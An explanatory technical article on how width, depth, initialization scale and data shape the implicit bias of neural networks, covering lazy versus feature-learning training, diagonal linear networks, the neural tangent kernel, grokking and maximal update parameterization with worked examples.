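# How Width, Depth and Data Change What Neural Networks Prefer to Learn

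## What implicit bias is, and what changes when a network grows

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs match the labels of a set of examples. Modern networks usually have far more weights than examples, so a great many settings of the weights match the labels perfectly but give different answers on new inputs. The *implicit bias* of a network is the preference of the network and its training procedure for some of these solutions over others. Many authors call the same idea "inductive bias" or "implicit regularization". Theorists study how the preference changes when a network becomes wider or deeper or trains on more data, because small networks take less compute to study but people use large ones in practice.

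Suppose a classifier is trained to sort pictures into classes A and B, and every A in its training set is a red square and every B is a blue circle. The rules "squares are A" and "red things are A" both fit all of these pictures, but they disagree on a red circle, which is B by shape and A by colour. Even a million more red squares and blue circles would not help. These are *ambiguous training data*, meaning that two or more rules fit them equally well but disagree on new inputs. The trained network will still give the red circle some label, so that label must come from the network's design and training.

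Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran an experiment close to this one. They generated pictures of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures, and built training sets in which two of these properties, say shape and colour, always went together and either one gave the label away. After training two standard image networks, they froze the weights and tested how well a simple linear classifier could read each property off the internal activity. Colour came through almost perfectly and shape much less well. When shape and texture were the redundant pair, shape won. The ranking matched what the classifier could read from the same kinds of network before any training, and sometimes the losing property became harder to read than it had been at the start. (A readout shows what the activity carries, which is not quite the same as the label that the network would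 give to a mismatched picture.)

*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) gives one reason for colour's advantage, which is that a single pixel is enough to identify a colour, while a shape takes many. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that an 18-layer image network's preference for a feature rose in proportion to the number of pixels that carried it. When the pixel counts were equal, the network showed no preference among colour, shape and texture.

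A linear model lets one compute such a preference by hand. Describe each picture by two numbers, a colour $c$ (red is $+a$, blue is $-a$) and a shape $s$ (a square is $+1$, a circle is $-1$). Let the model output $w_c c + w_s s$, with a target of $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B. Both training pictures impose the same equation, $a w_c + w_s = 1$, and so leave a whole line of perfect solutions. The pure colour rule $(1/a, 0)$ and the pure shape rule $(0, 1)$ both lie on it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting from zero, every step here points along $(a, 1)$, so training ends at

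$$(w_c, w_s) = \frac{(a, 1)}{a^2 + 1},$$

which is the perfect solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Its output on a red circle is $(a^2-1)/(a^2+1)$. With $a = 1$ this is exactly zero, a tie. With $a = 2$ it is $0.6$, and the red circle goes to A, as the colour rule would have it. Doubling the numbers that stand for colour has settled the matter, although the pictures contain the same information as before. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the general form of the result: gradient descent favours features that take large values on the data, because they need only small weights.

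Classical learning theory dealt with the surplus of solutions differently, by limiting *capacity*, the range of functions that a network can represent. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes an experiment that made this answer hard to defend. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones, and ordinary networks still fitted them almost perfectly. Networks of the same design, trained on the true labels, did well on new pictures. Limited capacity can't explain that success, because these networks were able to fit random labels, so something else must steer them toward sensible rules. The definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the training algorithm, the initialization (the random weights at the start), the parameterization and the path that training takes.

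*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the starting weights alone can matter. The researchers trained a nine-layer image network with plain gradient descent at a low learning rate (the size of each step) and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. At one batch size, every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data did not change the gap. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size to each weight, the gap shrank to about four percentage points, and a well-tuned version of the ordinary recipe removed it. Implicit bias therefore depends on both the network and its training recipe, so a claim about one recipe may not hold for another.

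### The terms

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. *Width* is the number of units in a layer, and *depth* is the number of layers. Lavie and colleagues point out that no theory yet explains how to divide a fixed number of weights between width and depth.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network's internal activity encodes, such as redness or the presence of a corner. A layer's output is a list of numbers, or vector, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. The further the output lies along the redness direction, the redder the input.

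A *residual connection* adds a layer's input $z$ to its output $g(z)$, giving $z + g(z)$, so the layer supplies only a correction to its input. Very deep networks usually depend on these connections, and anyone who adds more layers has to decide how much to shrink each correction to keep the sum from growing too large.

A *parameterization* is the rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change as a network grows. Networks need such a rule because a unit that adds up ten thousand random inputs produces a much larger sum than one that adds up a hundred, unless the weights shrink. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that in very wide networks, one rate of shrinking leaves the internal features practically frozen during training (*lazy training*), while another lets them adapt to the data (*feature learning*).

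A *kernel method* predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the kernel $K$. Its output for a new input $x$ is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$, and training sets only the weights $\alpha_i$. The linear model above is a kernel method whose kernel is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. With $a = 2$, the red circle $(2, -1)$ has similarity $3$ to the red square $(2, 1)$ and $-3$ to the blue circle $(-2, -1)$, so the model assigns it to A. Training cannot change these similarities, so a kernel method cannot learn a feature that its kernel lacks.

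### Four senses of "simple"

Most accounts describe implicit bias as a preference for simple functions, or *simplicity bias*. Das and colleagues identify "several inequivalent notions of simplicity" in the literature, and four of them matter most for questions of scale.

A function can be simple because it uses *few active features*. In the linear model, this means that most weights are zero. The usual mathematical proxy is a small $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute weights. Gradient descent in the example above instead minimized the squared $\ell_2$ norm, the sum of squared weights. With $a = 2$, the smallest sum of squares gives the blend $(0.4, 0.2)$, while the smallest sum of absolute values gives $(0.5, 0)$, which uses only colour. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys small networks in which the scale of the starting weights determines which of the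 two norms training minimizes.

Simplicity can also mean *low rank*. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions along which it acts, so a low-rank layer passes on only a few combinations of its inputs, however many units it has. Low rank and small norm can conflict, though some theorists once conjectured that they amount to much the same thing. One example is a two-by-two table with 1 in the upper right and lower left corners, 0 in the lower right, and a blank in the upper left. The common norms are all smallest when the blank is 0. As the entry in the blank grows, one of the table's two singular values (the strengths with which it acts along its independent directions) rises and the other falls towards zero, because their product stays at 1. The table therefore gets closer to rank one while its norm goes to infinity. Vardi reports that gradient training on table-filling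 problems can drive the norm towards infinity, which a preference for small norms would not explain. A tendency towards low rank would explain it, and theorists now favour that explanation for this class of models, though its bearing on nonlinear networks is still unclear.

*Short description* is the most ambitious sense. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Nobody can compute it in general, so experimenters use the compressed length of the function's outputs instead. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the more basic problem that length depends on the language. The rule "square" is longer than the rule "red" in a language whose basic words are pixel colours, but the two are equally short in a language with a word for "square". Counting adjustable parameters doesn't solve the problem either, because the family of curves $\sin(\alpha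 x)$ has a single parameter and, by the standard classical measure, infinite capacity. The senses can still coincide under the right conditions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small already amounts to a strong preference for short programs.

The last preference is for *low frequency*. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, and a high-frequency one wiggles. Lavie and colleagues demonstrate this preference by fitting curves with a sum of Legendre polynomials, which wiggle more as their degree rises. In the usual convention, high-degree polynomials take smaller values, so they need larger weights to contribute as much, and gradient descent uses them sparingly. Rescaling the polynomials changes the strength of this preference but not the set of curves the model can represent. Rescaling affected the error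 only when the polynomials outnumbered the samples, as parameters do in most modern networks. With fewer polynomials than samples, the data determined a single best fit.

"Frequency" can also describe an image, where coarse patterns are low-frequency content and fine grain is high-frequency content. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses the word this way and reports that networks relied on a few coarse components even where the fine ones predicted the label better. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) distinguishes the tendency to fit slow variation early in training from the tendency to end up with a simple function.

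Two theories can both predict that a network prefers the "simpler" solution and still disagree about the red circle, because they mean different things by "simpler". In the linear model with $a = 2$, the sparsest solution uses colour alone, while the solution whose output changes least steeply uses a blend of colour and shape. A network that depends only on this blend has rank one even though it uses both features. We can't compare the solutions by description length until we choose a language to describe them in.

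The disagreement also affects explanations of network size. The simplest perfect fit available to a large network is at least as simple as the simplest one available to a smaller network it contains, and Belkin has used this to explain why larger networks can do better. The argument is sound for any one measure of simplicity, but it assumes that training finds the simplest fit, and one can't draw a definite prediction from it without choosing a measure. A simpler fit also isn't necessarily a better one. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem they know of connects an individual function's simplicity to its success on new data, so each account has to assume that the two go together for the data at hand. Sometimes they don't, and the same preference that keeps networks from fitting noise also makes them rely on a *shortcut feature*, an easily learned property that predicts the label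 in training and fails elsewhere. For example, colour is a shortcut feature if the intended rule was shape.

### Abstract features, and what grows

An *abstract feature* tracks an underlying property whatever the surface form or context of the input. An abstract feature for squareness would respond to a red square, a blue one, a chalk outline and, in a system that also reads, the word "square". Researchers have reported that larger models rely on such features more than smaller models do. The closest finding in the review by Simon and colleagues is that the internal activity of different networks becomes more alike as the networks grow. This is consistent with larger models relying more on abstract features, but it doesn't test whether they do.

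Whether an abstract feature counts as simple depends on the sense of "simple". One abstract feature can describe varied data briefly by replacing many special cases, but it may take a lot of computation to extract from pixels. Small networks often prefer less abstract features. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) trained a network with 100 hidden units on pictures in which a symbol and a background pattern each indicated the class. The network then scored 96% on pictures with only the pattern and 33% on pictures with only the symbol. The same kind of network scored 100% when trained only on symbols, so the symbol was not too hard for it to learn.

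Developers tend to increase a model's width, depth and training data together, so an observation about "larger models" does not show which of the three is responsible, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. Lavie and colleagues note that under lazy training, fully connected networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity behave like shallow ones in the limit of infinite width, so depth can make no qualitative difference. Data has its effect in a different way. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a network switches from a simple rule to a complex one when the complex rule's better fit shortens the description of the data by more than the extra length of the rule. Both rules fit the red squares and blue circles equally well, so that saving is zero however many pictures there are. By the paper's reasoning, extra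 data matters only if the two rules fit it at least slightly differently.

Any claim about size and implicit bias therefore has to specify whether width, depth or data changes, which way the bias moves and in what sense of "simple", and whether the result depends on the parameterization. The parameterization is the easiest to overlook, because adding layers while keeping every other setting fixed may change more than the depth. When Das and colleagues went from 9 layers to 110 at the same low learning rate, the effect of large starting weights changed. The shallow network fitted its training data but did badly on new pictures, whereas the deep one increasingly failed to fit the training data.

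## Lazy training and feature learning in a small solvable network

The linear model worked out above always ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, kept the model linear in its inputs but wrote each coefficient as a difference of two squared weights:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2 .$$

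This model can represent exactly the same functions as the ordinary linear one. It is equivalent to a two-layer network, called a *diagonal linear network*, in which each input has its own hidden units and the weight into a unit equals the weight out of it. Every weight starts at the same value $\alpha$, so the squares cancel and the output starts at zero. The perfect fit that training reaches depends on $\alpha$.

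Take a single training example, $x = (1, 0.8, 0.8)$ with target $y = 1$. Any coefficients with $\beta_1 + 0.8\beta_2 + 0.8\beta_3 = 1$ fit it perfectly. Because the weights enter as squares, gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at a rate proportional to the weight's own size, as well as to the error and the input $x_i$. The weights therefore grow or shrink exponentially:

$$w_{\pm,i} = \alpha\, e^{\pm \nu x_i/2}, \qquad \beta_i = \alpha^2\left(e^{\nu x_i} - e^{-\nu x_i}\right).$$

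Here $\nu$ is a single number that starts at zero, rises as the errors add up over training, and stops changing when the model fits the example.

If $\alpha$ is large, the output reaches 1 while $\nu$ is still tiny. The bracket is then close to $2\nu x_i$, so the coefficients grow in proportion to the inputs and end at $x/2.28$, or about $(0.44, 0.35, 0.35)$. This is the solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. If $\alpha$ is small, $\nu$ has to become large before the output reaches 1, and $\beta_i$ is then close to $\alpha^2 e^{\nu x_i}$. The first coefficient is larger than each of the others by a factor of $e^{0.2\nu}$, which grows with $\nu$. In the limit $\alpha \to 0$, the other two coefficients vanish and training ends at $(1, 0, 0)$, the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. On the new input $(0, 1, 1)$, the lazy solution outputs 0.70 and the sparse one outputs 0.

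Woodworth and colleagues prove the general version for any number of examples. Whenever training reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimizes

$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}.$$

For small $z$, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, so a large $\alpha$ makes $Q_\alpha$ a sum of squares. For large $z$, $q(z)$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$, and as $\alpha$ shrinks the logarithm becomes nearly the same for every coefficient, which leaves a sum of absolute values. Choosing the perfect fit closest to the starting weights would give the same two limits as training, but different solutions in between.

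The $\ell_2$ limit is easier to reach than the $\ell_1$ limit. A moderately large $\alpha$ gives almost exactly the $\ell_2$ solution, but on some problems $\alpha$ must be exponentially small before the $\ell_1$ solution appears. Starting with tiny weights also slows training, because the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero. However, a small start lets the model learn a sparse rule from few examples. If only $r$ of $d$ inputs matter, the $\ell_1$ solution needs on the order of $r \log d$ random examples, while the $\ell_2$ solution needs on the order of $d$. This advantage depends on the true rule being sparse.

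### Deeper versions

Replacing the squares with $D$-th powers gives a diagonal network of depth $D$. Woodworth and colleagues found that plain gradient descent on the squared error has the same two limits at every depth, whereas an explicit penalty on the squared weights would favour ever sparser solutions as depth grew. Depth does change how quickly the model approaches the sparse limit. From depth three on, $\alpha$ no longer has to be exponentially small to get close to it.

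The effect is large even in the three-input example. The table gives the trained coefficients for squared and cubed weights. The two cases are matched so that $\alpha^2$ in the first starts at the same size as $\alpha^3$ in the second.

| Starting size of each power | Squared weights (depth 2) | Cubed weights (depth 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.44, 0.35, 0.35) | (0.44, 0.35, 0.35) |
| 0.01 | (0.59, 0.26, 0.26) | (0.74, 0.17, 0.17) |
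| 0.0001 | (0.79, 0.13, 0.13) | (0.99, 0.01, 0.01) |
| 0.000001 | (0.91, 0.06, 0.06) | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) |

With cubed weights, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so a small lead widens faster than under exponential growth. Depth therefore strengthens the preference for few active features in this model, but only when the weights start small. A deep network with large starting weights is as lazy as a shallow one. But diagonal networks never combine inputs, so this model can't be used to test whether depth builds new features out of old ones.

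### Linearizing a network

Any network whose weights barely move behaves much like the diagonal model at large $\alpha$. Near its starting weights $w_0$, a network is approximately

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0, x)$ lists how much the output on $x$ would change per unit change in each weight. In the approximation these numbers never change, so they act as a fixed set of features. The function may still be a very complicated function of $x$, but it is linear in the weights, and it is therefore a kernel method. Its kernel is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK):

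$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0, x').$$

For the two-layer diagonal network, the kernel is $K(x,x') = 8\alpha^2\, x\cdot x'$. This is a constant multiple of the ordinary dot product, so the lazy solution is the same one the plain linear model finds.

The kernel also determines the order of learning. Suppose training minimizes half the sum of squared errors in very small steps, and let $r$ be the list of current errors on the training examples. Each step moves the weights along the examples' gradients, so the output on any $x$ changes at the rate $-\sum_j K(x, x_j)\, r_j$. On the training set this gives $\dot r = -Kr$, where $K$ is the table of similarities between training examples, and so $r(t) = e^{-Kt} r(0)$. An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the examples that $K$ only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called its eigenvalue. The error along this pattern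 shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Errors along patterns with large eigenvalues shrink fastest, and if training stops early, the network may never learn the other patterns.

For example, suppose the coloured shapes come in all four combinations of colour and shape, with colour written as $\pm 2$ and shape as $\pm 1$, and the kernel is the dot product. The pattern "red versus blue" has eigenvalue 16 and "square versus circle" has eigenvalue 4, so the colour part of the error decays four times as fast. The pattern that separates red squares and blue circles from the other two combinations has eigenvalue zero, so training with this kernel cannot fit it. A network with a nonlinearity could learn this pattern by changing its features.

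### Scale, width and balance

Theorists first saw lazy training in networks with enormous numbers of units, and width looked like the cause. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced it to the scale of the output instead. Multiply a network's output by a large constant $\alpha$, and arrange for the output to start at zero. The weights now need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to produce the same change in output. The gradients change in proportion to that movement, so they hardly change at all. A network of any width becomes lazy if $\alpha$ is large enough. The general condition that Chizat and colleagues derive for squared error is

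$$\|f(w_0) - y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f(w_0)\|}{\|D f(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where $Df$ is the gradient and $D^2f$ is the rate at which the gradient changes. Training is lazy when the output can cover the distance to the labels before the gradient has changed much. In a network of $q$ layers with ReLU units and no added constants, multiplying every starting weight by $\lambda$ has the same effect as multiplying the output by $\lambda^q$, so the size of the starting weights and the output scale do the same job.

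Width matters through the multiplier that goes with it. For a two-layer network that sums $m$ units and multiplies the sum by $s(m)$, Chizat and colleagues bound the typical value of the left-hand side above by roughly

$$m^{-1/2} + \frac{1}{m\,s(m)}.$$

Under the common choice $s(m) = 1/\sqrt{m}$, both terms vanish as $m$ grows, and the network becomes lazy. With $s(m) = 1/m$, the second term stays at 1, and even an infinitely wide network can still learn features. Maximal update parameterization starts from how far individual weights move at each width under these choices.

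Woodworth and colleagues found the same interplay in a model that multiplies two matrices with $k$ hidden units between them. If the starting weights have typical size $\alpha$, the output starts at about $\alpha^2\sqrt{k}$, but the regime depends on $\alpha^2 k$. A wide model can therefore start with a tiny output and still be lazy. They trained such models to fill in a 10-by-10 table of rank one from 60 known entries. When $\alpha^2 k$ was well below 1, training produced a table close to the original, but when it was well above 1, the unknown entries stayed at their random starting values.

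The relative sizes of the layers matter too. The diagonal model above doesn't show this because both its layers have the same weights. If instead $\beta = uv$, with $u$ starting at 10 and $v$ at 0, the output still starts at zero, and gradient flow keeps $u^2 - v^2$ constant. To reach $\beta = 1$, $v$ rises to about 0.1 while $u$ moves only from 10 to 10.0005. Because $u$ barely changes, $\beta$ grows almost exactly in proportion to $v$, and training is lazy. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives exact solutions for a small model with such imbalances and finds that linear networks learn features rapidly only when all their layers learn at similar speeds. In nonlinear networks, however, feature learning can speed up when the early layers learn faster, plausibly because a small early weight vector can turn with little movement, and turning changes which inputs activate its unit.

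Even in the lazy diagonal model, inputs whose weights start larger receive larger coefficients. Woodworth and colleagues show that this effect disappears in the small-$\alpha$ limit. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) extends the analysis to diagonal networks whose two layers have separate weights, where the relative sizes and overall scale of the starting weights both affect the solution.

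### Which regime does better

Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional image networks lost accuracy when they trained lazily, and doubted that lazy training explains the success of neural networks. Woodworth and colleagues reported a similar pattern for a fully connected network with 5,000 hidden units trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Every version fitted all of the training labels, but the error on new digits was about 1.4% with small starting weights and about 2.4% with large ones. Freezing the random hidden layer and training only the output gave a similar 2.7%. The standard starting scale lay just outside the lazy regime.

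Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied the output scale over eleven orders of magnitude and trained 10 to 20 copies of each network. They found the boundary between the lazy and feature-learning regimes at an output scale proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$. Their main task was to sort pictures of clothes into two groups, using a network with three hidden layers and 10,000 training images. Fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks trained on small colour photographs did better when they learned features. The first result is hard to reconcile with the MNIST experiment, but the two studies used different data, training-set sizes, loss functions and optimizers, so we can't tell which difference matters. Still, the results show that feature learning isn't an advantage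 for every architecture and dataset.

Geiger and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with width in both regimes, which they attributed to smaller random differences between networks with different starting weights. Averaging the outputs of several medium-sized networks gave a similar gain. Wider networks can therefore do better without acquiring a different bias.

*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (Yeom, Ha and Lee, 2026) found that an intermediate strength of feature learning worked best in all four standard image networks it tested, contrary to a common view that stronger feature learning always helps in classification with enough training time. The experiments multiplied each network's output by a constant $c$, with smaller $c$ giving stronger feature learning, and trained every network to at least 99% accuracy on its training images. For one network on a 100-class image collection,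 accuracy rose from 53.57% at the default $c = 1$ to 59.76% at $c = 1/16$. The default was too lazy, but making $c$ much smaller than the best value also hurt.

Yeom and colleagues explain this with a two-layer ReLU network that learns to separate two noisy clusters. When the weights start very small, the units first spend a long time turning towards the average of the training examples in each class, while the output hardly grows. With a limited sample, this average points somewhat away from the true centre of the class, so units that align with it too closely pick up the sampling error, which they call over-alignment. If the weights start larger, the units point in more varied directions and the network overfits in the usual way. The best starting scale balances over-alignment against this overfitting.

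As the dataset grows, the sample average approaches the true centre and the best starting scale falls towards zero, so the theory predicts that stronger feature learning becomes worthwhile. Its upper estimate for the best $c$ falls as the square of the number of examples and in proportion to width, and small convolutional networks followed this trend closely. However, the proof assumes that training examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions, and the analysis does not cover adaptive optimizers, data augmentation or transformers.

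### Do lazy networks learn any features?

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue that single units in a lazy network stay fixed but whole layers do not, although lazy networks are usually described as having fixed internal features. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on text and measured how far its last hidden layer moved. At a width of 10,000, the largest change in any one unit averaged 0.10, and the length of the whole layer's change averaged 4.9. At a width of 30,000, the figures were 0.14 and 10.6. They also argue that the dot product between the layer's responses to two inputs keeps changing during training, even at infinite width.

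The objection is right that many tiny changes can add up, since otherwise a lazy network could not learn anything. But the argument uses a dot product summed over all units, without dividing by width. The starting value of that sum grows with width, so a change of fixed size becomes negligible relative to it, and the similarity between two inputs stays nearly the same per unit. The measurements also don't show that single-unit changes vanish, since the largest change rose slightly between the two widths. And a change in the features doesn't show that the new features are useful. In an earlier test by Yang and Hu, word representations from the lazy limit scored near zero on analogies, though St-Arnaud and colleagues point out that the proof behind that test assumed a single hidden layer and no nonlinearity.

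### Grokking

A network can also pass from lazy training to feature learning during a single training run. In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves sharply. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that the early fit is the lazy solution and the delay is the time the network takes to learn features.

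They worked this out in a two-layer network whose inputs are $D$ random numbers and whose target is the square of one weighted sum of them. Each unit applies $\phi(h) = h + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$, so $\epsilon$ controls how easily the starting features express squares. At the start of training, the NTK has an eigenvalue of $1/D$ for linear patterns and $2\epsilon/D^2$ for quadratic patterns, or 0.01 and 0.0001 when $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. A lazy network would then need on the order of 10,000 examples to learn the target, while a network that learns features might need only on the order of 100. Grokking occurs when the number of training examples is between these two values. The network first fits the examples with a linear function, which doesn't help on new inputs because the target has no linear part, and its error on them rises. Later the weights turn towards the relevant direction,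 the linear part of the network's function cancels, and the error falls.

Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by changing the output scale alone. A larger scale made the network lazier and lengthened the delay, and a small enough scale removed grokking. Lowering $\epsilon$ also lengthened the delay, but it reduced the final error, because a network with poor starting features had to learn better ones.

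Grokking also depends on the amount of data. With too few examples the network never generalizes, and with very many the training error tracks the test error throughout, so there is no delay. Another experiment used eigenvectors of the starting NTK as labels. The network learned the top eigenvector immediately, grokked the 70th and failed on the 100th. Changing the output scale also controlled grokking on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) that learned modular addition with an adaptive optimizer.

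Earlier accounts attributed grokking to *weight decay*, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, but this can't be the whole explanation. The diagonal model shows how weight decay could cause grokking. For given coefficients, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is $\sum_i |\beta_i|$. That sum is 1.14 for the lazy solution $(0.44, 0.35, 0.35)$ and 1 for $(1, 0, 0)$, so a weak penalty would slowly move a network that had already fitted the example from the lazy solution to $(1, 0, 0)$. Without the penalty, a perfect fit leaves no error to drive further change, so the network stays at the lazy solution. However, Kumar and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the size of the weights increased during training. In their account, the lazy fit is imperfect, and the remaining error continues to change the features.

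Concurrent and later work mostly supports the lazy-to-rich account. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves quantitative bounds for both phases. In experiments in *Get rich quick*, unbalanced layers that sped up feature learning also shortened the time to grokking in modular arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues do not predict exactly how long the delay will last or explain the effect of adaptive optimizers. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it also remains unclear whether changes in weight size cause the late improvement or merely accompany it.

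## How maximal update parameterization keeps wide networks learning features

Chizat and colleagues found that whether a very wide two-layer network stays lazy depends on the multiplier in front of its output. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to any depth and proposed a scaling rule called *maximal update parameterization*, or μP. With μP, widening the network doesn't affect how much the features in each layer change during training. Their main model is the *multilayer perceptron*, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Two layers of weights are enough to show the problem that μP solves.

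### One training step at different widths

Take a network with $n$ hidden units, no nonlinearity and a single number $x$ as its input:

$$f(x) = s \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i u_i x .$$

The weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start as random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the multiplier $s$ depends on width. The feature of unit $i$ is $u_i x$. Suppose the only training example is $x = 1$ with target 2, the output starts at zero, and training minimizes half the squared error.

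The *NTK parameterization* uses $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$. The derivative of the output with respect to $u_i$ is then $v_i/\sqrt{n}$, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $1/2$ adds $v_i/\sqrt{n}$ to $u_i$ and $u_i/\sqrt{n}$ to $v_i$. Each feature therefore changes by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its starting size, which is 10% at width 100 and 1% at width 10,000. The constants differ in other networks, but the trend is the same. The output still reaches the target in this one step, because each of the $n$ units adds about $(u_i^2 + v_i^2)/n$ to it, for a total of about 2.

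Now let $s = 1/n$ and multiply the learning rate by $n$. The step adds $v_i$ to $u_i$ and $u_i$ to $v_i$, so both weights become $u_i + v_i$. The new output is the average of $(u_i + v_i)^2$, which is again about 2. Both networks have fitted the example, but in this one the typical feature changes by about as much as its starting size at any width.

Adding a second input coordinate, set to 0 in the training example, shows the effect of this movement. Before training, the average squared response of the hidden units is 1 for both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. After the step with $s = 1/n$, it is 2 for $(1,0)$ and still 1 for $(0,1)$, so the hidden layer has become more sensitive to the coordinate that predicted the label. With $s = 1/\sqrt n$, the average for $(1,0)$ rises only to $1 + 1/n$, or 1.0001 at width 10,000.

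Yang and Hu track a similar average, the *feature kernel*, which is the product of the responses to two inputs, averaged over units. It stays at its starting value in the infinitely wide NTK network but changes in the network with the $1/n$ multiplier. This matters for *transfer learning*, in which people train a network on one task, freeze its features and fit a new output layer for another task. The result depends on the features only through the feature kernel, so in the NTK limit the first round of training doesn't help. Yang and Hu prove that it doesn't help even when the second round adjusts all the weights.

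### A rule for every layer

A deeper network has input weights, hidden weights (between one hidden layer and the next) and output weights. Yang and Hu describe a parameterization by three kinds of exponent, $a_l$, $b_l$ and $c$. Layer $l$ uses the weights $W^l = n^{-a_l} w^l$, where training adjusts $w^l$. The entries of $w^l$ start with standard deviation $n^{-b_l}$. The learning rate is $\eta\, n^{-c}$, where $\eta$ does not depend on the width $n$.

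| Exponent | Layer | Standard | NTK | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (multiplier) | input | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| | hidden | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| | output | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $b$ (starting size) | input | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| | hidden | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| | output | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $c$ (learning rate) | all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in last-layer features | | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | constant |

The *standard parameterization* is the default in the programming library PyTorch. Its usual learning rate does not shrink with width, but training is stable only if the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/width ($c = 1$).

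Different exponents can describe the same training run. Adding any number $\theta$ to every $a_l$, subtracting it from every $b_l$ and lowering $c$ by $2\theta$ leaves the network's function unchanged at every step. With $\theta = -1/2$, the exponents of the two-layer network with $s = 1/n$ become those in the μP column of the table. Several groups had already studied that network under the name *mean-field* parameterization, and μP generalizes it to deeper networks.

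The columns are easier to compare through the weights $W^l$ that the network uses. In all three, the input weights start at a constant size and the hidden weights at $1/\sqrt n$. The output weights start at $1/\sqrt n$ under the standard and NTK rules, but at $1/n$ under μP. Smaller output weights mean smaller gradients for the layers below, so μP uses larger learning rates there. Its effective learning rate is proportional to $n$ for the input weights, constant in $n$ for the hidden weights and proportional to $1/n$ for the output weights.

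A linear network with two hidden layers, $f = VWUx$, shows why the standard parameterization fails. Suppose training updates only the middle matrix $W$, and let $h = Ux$ be the activity of the first hidden layer. One step with learning rate $\epsilon$ changes the output by $\epsilon\,\|V\|^2\|h\|^2$ times the error. Under the standard parameterization, $\|V\|^2$ is about 1, but $\|h\|^2$ grows in proportion to the width $n$. At width 1,000, a learning rate of 0.1 would move the output by roughly a hundred times the error. The learning rate must therefore fall as $1/n$, which makes each feature in the second hidden layer change by only about $1/\sqrt n$.

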